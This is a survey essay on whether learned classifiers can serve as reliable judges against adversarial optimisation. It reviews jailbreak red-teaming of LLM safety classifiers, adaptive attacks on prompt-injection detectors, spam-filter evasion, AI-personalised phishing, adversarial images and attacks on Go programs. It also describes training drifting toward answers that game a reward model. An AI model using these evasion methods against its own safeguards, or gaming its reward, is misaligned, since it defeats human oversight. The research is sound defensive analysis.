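# Whether learned classifiers can be reliable judges when something is optimising against them

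## What it means to optimise against a classifier

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, learns from many messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. It then gives each new message a score and sends mail above a certain score to the junk folder. AI developers now rely on classifiers for more important jobs, such as screening the requests people send to chatbots or grading a model's answers during training, and researchers have tried them as lie detectors. In jobs like these, the classifier acts as a judge because its output determines what a system allows, rewards or accepts as true.

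Classifiers used as judges usually have something optimising against them. A spammer rewrites a message until the filter lets it through. A chatbot user looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. A model in training drifts towards answers that earn a high grade, whether or not they are good. These are all examples of adversarial optimisation, in which a person, program or training process searches for inputs that the judge passes but should not. Whether a learned judge can stay reliable under such a search is disputed.

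One answer is that good classifiers already withstand determined attackers. The best evidence for this comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, here meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

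The other answer is that any learned judge fails once something optimises against it hard enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences of language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors. An automated search evaded three of these more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

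These results conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and said explicitly that they were asking whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. The Anthropic team measured that effort. A judge can be breakable in principle but hard to break in practice, and a good part of the disagreement is about which of those facts matters for a given job.

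*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also supports the pessimists. It proves that, for some language models, no filter running much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, cryptographic devices that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The authors acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but it doesn't show how often they fail on the models people use.

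### From a score to a verdict

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. The simplest is a linear probe, which reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text) instead of the text itself. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the request. Probes appeal to developers because they need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that one probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, or word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

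Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more unacceptable inputs but also flags more acceptable ones (false positives). Raising it lets more unacceptable inputs through (misses). No threshold eliminates both kinds of error when the scores of the two groups overlap. They overlap heavily in cyber security, where a request to check your own code for holes looks a lot like a request to find holes in somebody else's.

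Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave a false positive on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a miss a weight of 5, and a false positive on a harmless security question a weight of 2, then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total on a validation set. At that threshold, their selected probe, a more complex variant of the linear probe, flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests. In most of its comparisons, the Anthropic team instead fixed the false positive rate first. It set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and then measured what attackers could get through.

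Adding a second classifier can ease the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In Anthropic's final system, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which contributes to the final decision. The probe can then flag traffic more readily, because a flag only triggers the second check and doesn't itself affect the user.

### Average cases and chosen ones

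The 8.6% miss rate looks respectable. On attack requests that another model had disguised, the same probe with the same threshold missed 42.5%.

A test score is an average over inputs that somebody collected, and an optimiser does not draw from that collection. Suppose a judge errs on one ordinary input in 10,000. A test of 5,000 such inputs has about a 61% chance of showing no errors, but an attacker needs to find only one. Inputs unlike any in the collection are a worse problem, because the test contains no information about them. A judge can fail on such inputs even when nothing is optimising against it. In the Gemini study, a basic linear probe missed 14% of short attack requests and 99% of those in very long prompts.

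Rando, Zhang and colleagues grant in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that their worst-case performance has barely improved. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, formally define robustness as the largest change in a model's output that any permitted change in the input could cause. Computing that maximum exactly is intractable for most practical systems. An attack gives only a lower bound on it, so a failed attack may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. This problem came up repeatedly in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Schwinn and colleagues recount that most of the heuristic defences proposed in that field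 were later broken, often by attack methods that already existed when the defence came out.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face, are therefore important. Nasr and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps against MELON, a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material a model will read. (MELON runs the model twice and compares the results, and is not itself a trained classifier.) Their automated search beat MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of it, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Some authors use "adaptive" more loosely. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker learns about the defence by querying it for up to ten rounds, and refines the attack from the replies.

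### Who optimises, and with what feedback

An outside attacker is the easiest optimiser to picture. Each attempt takes time or money and could lose the attacker their account, but they can reuse whatever works and share it with others.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer can optimise against a classifier even when nobody intends to fool it. Suppose a system generates a hundred answers, a classifier scores them, and the system keeps the top one. If some bad answers score very well, a larger batch is more likely to contain one, and the system will select it. Selection can only choose among answers the model already produces at some rate, which limits the damage.

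Training removes that limit. Here the judge is often a reward model, a model trained to score outputs, and each round of training shifts the model being trained towards outputs that score well. An answer it would once have given one time in a million can become common. Past some point the score may keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. Training and outside attack can also overlap. One of the methods Nasr and colleagues used was to train an attacking language model on feedback from its target.

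How fast an optimiser makes progress depends on what it can learn from the judge. With white-box access, it can see the judge's internals and compute a gradient, which shows how to change each part of the input to move the score. If it sees only the score, it must try a change and check whether the score rises or falls. The least informative feedback is a single bit, flagged or not flagged. Score-only and single-bit feedback are both forms of black-box access, though some authors reserve the term for the single bit.

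Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, worked out what the difference is worth. If each reply leaks I bits of information about whether an attack will work, and the attacker will accept a failure probability of ε, their bound on the number of queries N is

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and much less when the answer is nearly always the same. If 999 replies in 1,000 are "flagged", each carries at most about 0.011 bits on average, and by one information-theoretic bound an attacker who wants a 99% chance of success needs at least about 580 queries. In the experiments reported with that bound, on seven language models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about a hundred when the model's token probabilities were also visible, and a few dozen when its written reasoning was. The attacks targeted the models'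 own safeguards rather than separate classifiers, so the ratios probably apply to classifiers better than the counts do. For jailbreaks, success was itself judged by a learned classifier, a commercial moderation system.

Hiding the classifier's score is worth doing because it slows an outside attack, though it doesn't make one impossible. It doesn't help when the optimiser is a training process, because that process receives the score for every output throughout training.

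Gradients matter less for text than this ranking suggests. An image can change by tiny amounts in any direction, but a sentence changes a word at a time, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable. One well-known gradient method needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune twenty tokens. People succeeded more often with fewer resources. On a subset of defences where the researchers compared human red-teamers with automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the humans, taken together, in all of them.

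### Three sums

Suppose a judge misses 0.1% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 attempts would bring it above 99%.

The 63% assumes that attempts are independent and the miss rate is fixed, but an attack can break both assumptions. A thousand near-copies of one bad idea may be worth little more than a single attempt, because a judge that catches one will tend to catch the rest. An attacker who learns from each reply does better on later attempts than on early ones, and can simply repeat the first success. The true chance of a miss could therefore be higher or lower than 63%. Anthropic's red-teaming found one serious hole in 198,000 attempts, where a 0.1% rate would give 198. But the team counted a hole as serious only if it yielded answers to more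 than five of the eight test questions, which is much harder to achieve than one miss.

The second sum is about selection. Suppose a judge accepts every good candidate and 0.1% of the bad ones. If 1% of candidates are good, then 1,000 candidates contain 10 good ones and 990 bad ones. The judge accepts all 10 good ones and about one bad one, so roughly 9% of what it accepts is bad. If the task is harder and only 0.01% of candidates are good, then among 10,000 candidates it accepts the one good one and about ten bad ones, so roughly 91% of what it accepts is bad. The judge is the same in both cases, but the base rate, the share of candidates that are bad, has risen from 99% to 99.99%.

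The assumption most likely to fail here is that the miss rate stays fixed. Training on the judge's verdicts may teach a model to produce the kind of bad answer that passes. If that raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%, the share of passing answers that are bad rises from 9% to about half in the easier case. Detecting this increase requires ground truth, meaning correct labels established independently of the judge. Such labels may not exist for hard tasks, and methods for judging work that the judge could not do or check unaided are called scalable oversight.

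For the third sum, take the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on a month of real traffic and apply it to an invented total of 100 million exchanges. That gives 50,000 flags. If 100 of the exchanges are truly harmful and the classifier catches every one, 0.2% of the flags are correct. The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to monitors of language models, is

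share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

where π is the base rate, s the share of harmful inputs caught and q the false positive rate. When π is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that the ROC curve, the usual plot of catches against false positives across thresholds, doesn't reveal the problem, because the curve does not depend on how common the harmful cases are. Accuracy hides it too, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) explains: a classifier that always gives the common answer looks excellent. In this example, flagging nothing at all would be right 99.9999% of the time, which beats the real classifier's 99.95%.

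Whether it matters that only 0.2% of flags are correct depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers a refusal, one exchange in 2,000 is wrongly refused and most users never notice. If it triggers an accusation or an account suspension, 499 out of 500 are mistakes, and reducing that to one in two would require a false positive rate about 500 times lower. The calculation also assumes that the classifier catches all 100 harmful exchanges, which attackers will try to prevent. If they get half of them past the classifier, the operator will still see about 50,000 flags.

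## Spam filters

Spam filtering is the longest-running case of a learned judge facing people who profit from fooling it. The standard filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines those counts for the words in a new message. (It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of each other, which they aren't.) In logarithms, the combination is a sum:

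log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Suppose half of all mail is spam, "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, and "winner" appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. The words are then 10 and 8 times as common in spam. Adding the logarithms of these ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the odds that a message with both words is spam are 10 × 8, or 80 to 1. If a correct verdict scores 1, a missed spam scores −1 and a blocked legitimate message scores −10, blocking has the higher expected score only when the odds exceed 5.5 to 1, so the filter blocks this message.

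The sender then adds "meeting", which is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and "attached", which is five times as common. The odds fall to 80 / 20, or 4 to 1, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. This works because the filter relies on learned associations between words and spam, and the sender chooses the words. Protecting legitimate mail more strictly makes the sender's job easier. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000, the threshold rises to about 500 to 1 and the original message gets through without the added words.

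### Filter and spammer as players

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game. The filter's payoffs work as in the example above. The spammer gains from each message that gets through but loses some of that gain with each change, because a heavily altered advert sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that bring a message under the threshold with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of a delivery. In the simplest experiment, a delivery was worth 20 and each added word reduced the gain by 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

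The filter then gets a move. It can work out how the spammer would disguise any given message, so for each incoming message it adds up the probabilities of all the originals that could have led to it:

P(this message | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), over every original that the spammer would send in this form

A message padded with innocent words that scores just under the old threshold now looks much more suspicious. Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

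| What the spammer does | Misses, ordinary filter | Misses, filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps up to 20 words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The second filter recovered most of that loss with at most one false positive, but the experiment's assumptions strongly favoured it. Each side knew the other's costs, the spammer assumed that the filter had not adapted, and the filter was given the spammer's exact strategy.

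When the spammer and the filter kept taking turns adapting, and the spammer could only add words, the game never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer used as padding became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later the filter treated them as harmless again. The adapting filter still beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but Dalvi and colleagues thought that filters would always need some human upkeep.

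### How many queries it takes

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how much a spammer could learn by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrived. They count a classifier as reverse-engineered once the attacker finds an input that passes at the lowest possible cost, or within a fixed multiple of it, even if the attacker can't reconstruct the classifier. They call a type of classifier vulnerable if the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the classifier's description, since exponential growth would make the attack impractical.

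Linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which score an input by a weighted sum as a linear probe does, are vulnerable under the simple cost functions that Lowd and Meek studied. When the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. When the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a simple search always finds a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, so an attacker can beat the filter without fully understanding it.

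Lowd and Meek measured how many queries an attacker needs to get spam past filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the median attack on naive Bayes took 261,000 queries and the longest took about 6.5 million. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median was 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against another kind of linear classifier. The attacks typically changed between 10 and 34 words. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other classifier, the attack could not begin because no swap of words in the body changed the classification.

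The filters in this experiment blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which few providers would tolerate. A more lenient filter would probably have been easier to get past. On the other hand, these filters never changed, and nobody was watching for an account that received thousands of similar messages. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowing how to beat a filter would still help after it was retrained. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, had already complained that researchers generally treated spam as a static problem of sorting text, when real filters face a changing stream of mail.

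### Claims and measurements

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, a page for Gmail users, reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. (Phishing is mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money, or into opening something harmful.) At those rates, up to roughly 10,000 bad messages a minute could still get through. Outsiders can't easily check the percentage, because they would need to know how much bad mail arrived without anyone reporting it.

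Google's claims for RETVec are harder to interpret. RETVec converts text into numbers for a classifier and is designed to handle misspellings, look-alike characters and similar disguises. Google (2023) said that adding it to Gmail's spam classifier improved the detection rate by 38% over the baseline and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. Both are relative changes, and the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. If the classifier caught 38% more spam, it had been catching at most about 72% before. In that case, the figure must describe something narrower than Gmail's overall catch rate, perhaps one component or a harder subset of mail.

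Microsoft (2026) compared its Defender product with rival email gateways and reported that, between February and April, Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next best. The comparison used real traffic, but Microsoft ran it and sells Defender.

The better commercial filters score similarly high in independent tests. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, for the testing firm Virus Bulletin, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 ordinary legitimate ones through 11 products over 16 days in May. The nine products that earned certification caught between 99.385% and 99.988% of the spam and at least 99.5% of the phishing, and flagged none of the ordinary legitimate mail. Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 68% of the spam and 55% of the phishing, and flagged 3.3% of the legitimate messages. The top scores have been steady. Bitdefender's filter caught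 99.992% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025), 99.979% in the March 2026 review and 99.982% in May.

The test included only 1,177 legitimate messages, so a filter that blocked none of them could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.25%. Half the products were tested on condition that their results stayed private, and the public results include neither Gmail nor Microsoft. The spam came from three outside feeds, which probably contain very little mail written for a single recipient.

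So far, text written by language models doesn't seem to have hurt the best filters much. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reported on a study by the security company Barracuda and university researchers, who estimated that AI was writing about half of all spam. A year later, the certified products were still catching more than 99% of spam. The 51% estimate is biased, however, because the researchers studied malicious mail that Barracuda had already detected, so the sample excluded any AI-written messages that got past its filter.

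*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reports an earlier laboratory test that found more damage. It compared several filters' results on 1,200 emails before and after language models rewrote the phishing ones. Under the more effective kind of rewriting, Gmail's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.0%, which is about 106 more mistakes, and that of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, fell from 95.8% to 86.5%. These filters are two years older than those in Virus Bulletin's latest test, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that filters relied a good deal on wording in 2024, and that a filter relying on wording alone would perform badly against rewritten phishing.

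### Why the misses are tolerable

Modern filters use much more than wording. The SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards let a receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain in its address. Providers also track how recipients react to each sender. According to Leave Me Alone, a service that helps people unsubscribe from mailing lists, Google advises senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1% and to avoid reaching 0.3%. A spammer can reword a message quickly, but a good sending history takes time to build, and three complaints per thousand messages can damage it.

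The complaints also supply fresh labels. Because they come from people who have read the message, they are close to ground truth about what the provider's filter missed. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits a new language model with reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Some labels remain a matter of taste, since the recipient's opinion is almost the only ground truth for whether a message is spam or wanted mail. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that language models struggled with that distinction, though they were good at spotting phishing without special training.

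To make money, a spammer has to get a message past the filter to many people. Some of them will report it, and the provider can then retrain the filter or block the sender. Someone who sends millions of messages might be able to make the 261,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's experiment, but doing so would be worthwhile only if what they learned stayed useful for long enough.

Dalvi and colleagues' cost condition explains why even a breakable filter can make spam unprofitable. The average cost of getting one message delivered is

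cost per delivery = cost per attempt / miss rate

If the filter misses one spam message in 1,000, the spammer pays for 1,000 attempts for each message delivered. Cutting the miss rate to one in 10,000 makes each delivery ten times as expensive. When each delivered message earns very little, that can make the spammer give up, even though the filter still misses some messages.

The harm from each miss is usually small as well. Dalvi and colleagues called one spam message reaching a user "a relatively insignificant event", and considered blocking legitimate mail far worse. Providers can also remove a message after delivery. Microsoft says that Defender now accounts for about 96% of the malicious mail that it and add-on products remove this way, but this figure doesn't show how much malicious mail stays in inboxes.

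### Targeted phishing

This evidence may show only that filters deter attackers who invest little effort, and the classifiers themselves may not be robust. Targeted phishing, or spear phishing, is a good test because it removes most of the conditions that help against bulk spam. The attacker writes to one person or a few, so there may be no complaints until the damage is done. A single success can give the attacker access to a company's network. The attacker also may not need to build a reputation. Among the hardest samples in the May test, Răileanu and Luca described one phishing message that arrived through the notification system of a well-known software company and another from what looked like a hijacked business account. Both passed the authentication checks because the sending systems were genuine.

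Personalising such messages used to take a person's time. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, compared with 10.0% for emails that language models personalised from public web pages and 24.2% for emails that people personalised. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), emails that language models wrote from social media data scored 75–92% for personalisation, against 8.6% for a sample of real phishing reports, though language models did most of the scoring.

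Neither result measures how often such emails get past a filter, and the cost per click depends heavily on that rate. If a filter stopped 99.9% of the $0.03 emails, each delivered email would cost $30 and, at a 10% click rate, each click would cost $300. If it stopped only half, a click would cost 60 cents. High catch rates on bulk mail don't show which figure is closer. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda estimate that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. A filter could therefore catch 99.9% of phishing emails and still miss every spear-phishing email.

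The objection is therefore mostly right about what the spam record can prove, but it goes too far if it implies that spammers are weak opponents. They have had decades to practise and send enough mail to test many variations. Filters have held up against them with the help of constant retraining, user complaints and checks on who is sending.

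## Image classifiers and Go programs

Spam filters get a lot of help from outside the classifier, but research on image classifiers tests the classifier alone. The standard experiment gives an attacker a fixed classifier, a full view of its internals and unlimited attempts, then measures how often the classifier still answers correctly. Szegedy and colleagues started this work more than a decade ago, when they found that adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice, could fool deep neural networks.

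### How tiny changes add up

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The usual rule lets the attacker change every number by at most ε = 8/255, or about 3% of its full range. The attacker's problem is then

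maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where x is the image, y its correct label, δ the list of changes, f the classifier and θ its learned weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a cat scores 0.5. Changing one number by 8/255 moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every number that has a positive weight and raise every number that has a negative one, so that every change lowers the score. Together the changes lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, to −0.46.

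Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.017. With n inputs, the effect of the attacker's changes grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random changes grows in proportion to √n. The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore about 55-fold here, and about 388-fold for a colour image 224 pixels square. Tests with random noise are very weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against an attacker.

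A deep network behaves roughly like a linear model under small enough changes to its input, with the gradient in place of the weights. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack on published image classifiers. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 model labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

### Training on the attacks

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Formally, the trainer looks for the weights that solve

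min over θ of E [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is the trainer's response to it. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter also anticipated its opponent's best move, but it knew the spammer's exact strategy. Adversarial training has to find the attacks itself. It usually does so with ten small gradient steps per image, which makes each training step about nine times as expensive as normal, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

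Ten steps won't always find the worst possible δ, so a model can resist the attacks used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Even so, adversarial training has held up. A well-known version from 2018 still classifies 44% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly on RobustBench.

### Defences that didn't last

Most other defences did much worse. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences, published at leading machine learning conferences, that adaptive attacks later bypassed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues described a common reason for such failures, which they called obfuscated gradients. Some defences add randomness, or a processing step that has no useful gradient, and a standard attack then stalls because it has no reliable gradient to follow. The images that fool the classifier still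 exist, and attackers could find them again once they averaged over the randomness or replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation.

Four defences at the bottom of the RobustBench table label between 89% and 94% of ordinary images correctly, but none labels more than 1.35% of attacked images correctly. All four date from 2019 and 2020, and two appeared at major conferences.

A standard set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Adding a component called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained model raised its score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When evaluators adapted the attack to MeanSparse, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's 73.71%.

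Schwinn and colleagues describe a simple check that would have exposed some of the bad evaluations. The evaluator lets the attack change the image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, because it can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the defence still seems to work, the attack is faulty.

### Adding a detector

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacked images is much harder than it looks. It looks easier than classification because a detector only needs to tell that something is wrong with an image, not what the image originally showed.

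In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

Take an attacked image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, use its label, which must be correct. If the detector rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that label instead. The search can't come up empty, because x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whichever image x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

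d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance between two images. So x′ lies in the region where the detector never accepts a wrong label, and the classifier's answer is correct. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long to run in practice, so nobody could deploy this classifier. Tramèr used it to check whether published claims about detectors were believable. He worked out what robust classifier each of 14 published detectors would imply. Twelve of those classifiers would have been far more robust than any known classifier. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% accuracy against changes of a certain size, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half that size. The best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the detectors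 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of them completely.

This argument is weaker if slow classifiers are easier to build than fast ones, as they might be, because the implied breakthroughs would then be less surprising. Tramèr replied that nobody knew how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the main shortage seemed to be of training data. Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees, which weak attacks can't inflate, support his view. A detector with a proven accuracy of 37% at one distance closely matched a classifier with a proven accuracy of 39% at half that distance.

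Adding a detector to an image classifier therefore lets it withstand changes at most about twice as large. The theorem doesn't settle whether the same is true for text, because it requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Even for images, the usual measure for adversarial patches (conspicuous stickers placed in an image) fails that condition. Schwinn and colleagues add that a detector for language can also look for the meaning of a harmful request or answer, though adaptive attacks have beaten many of those detectors too.

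### How far the best models have got

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly labels 73.71% of attacked images and 93.68% of unaltered ones. Bartoldson and colleagues built it in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top RobustBench model correctly labels 42.66% of attacked images and 75.22% of unaltered ones.

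The most robust model's 93.68% is about one point below the 94.78% of the ordinary model on the same leaderboard, but well below the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%. The most robust model therefore makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 models trail the best ordinary one by an average of 21 points. Some of that gap comes from older or smaller network designs. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average accuracy gap fell from 12 points to 7.6, which is still large for a judge that handles mostly honest traffic.

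Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it becomes

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model, D the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms, but E stays. The fitted value of E corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% on attacked images, so the formula predicts that no amount of scaling would get past that point.

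Getting close to it would need about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their own best model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. The extrapolation spans nearly nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor, and a better training method would change the curve altogether. It is still strong evidence that current methods need more than extra hardware.

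The 90% ceiling arose because some of the attacked images mislead people too. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their model had got wrong, and they often got them wrong as well. If people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%. In 727 cases the team judged that the image no longer clearly showed the original object, and some of these images clearly showed something else. Without those cases, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Part of the apparent failure therefore comes from a faulty test, but a gap of 17 points remains. The human figures are based only on those three team members.

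A year later, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, still described CIFAR-10 robustness as unsolved. They studied a different use of computing power, letting a model do more work on each input after training. Earlier research had found that longer reasoning helped language models resist many text attacks, but it helped much less against altered images. Attacks on a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

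McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of a model that answers questions about pictures, with no adversarial training, some, and a great deal. They told each version to ignore any writing in the picture, then measured how hard it was for an attacker with white-box access to make it repeat that writing. The instruction made the most heavily trained version much harder to attack, but gave no protection to the version with no adversarial training. Extra computation can therefore add to a model's existing robustness, which slightly weakens Tramèr's reply, but it doesn't seem to create robustness in a model that has none.

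### Whether tiny changes are the right test

Real attackers rarely need their changes to be invisible. A spammer can rewrite half a message as long as the sales pitch survives, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or put a sticker on it. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that image defences that do well against tiny changes may fail against simple colour shifts, changes in the weather or physical objects placed in the scene. A score of 73.71% would then overstate how well a defence resists real attackers.

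The test is too harsh in other ways. Few real attackers can see a classifier's weights, and many would lose their accounts long before they finished searching. The test also counts an image as a failure if even one of the allowed changes fools the classifier, however hard that change was to find.

Researchers chose tiny changes mainly because they make success easy to define. If nobody can see the change, the correct label should stay the same, and researchers can compare results under one rule. The 727 doubtful images show that even this assumption is sometimes wrong. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how often a filter in real use will fail. It does show that a classifier can be right about nearly every ordinary input and wrong about nearly every input chosen to fool it, and that more than a decade of work on a small, clearly stated version of the problem has only partly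 fixed this.

### Superhuman Go programs

The objection about invisible changes doesn't apply to Go, because the attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network that takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then looks ahead through possible continuations and uses those estimates to choose between them. Researchers measure the amount of looking ahead in "visits" per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

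Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

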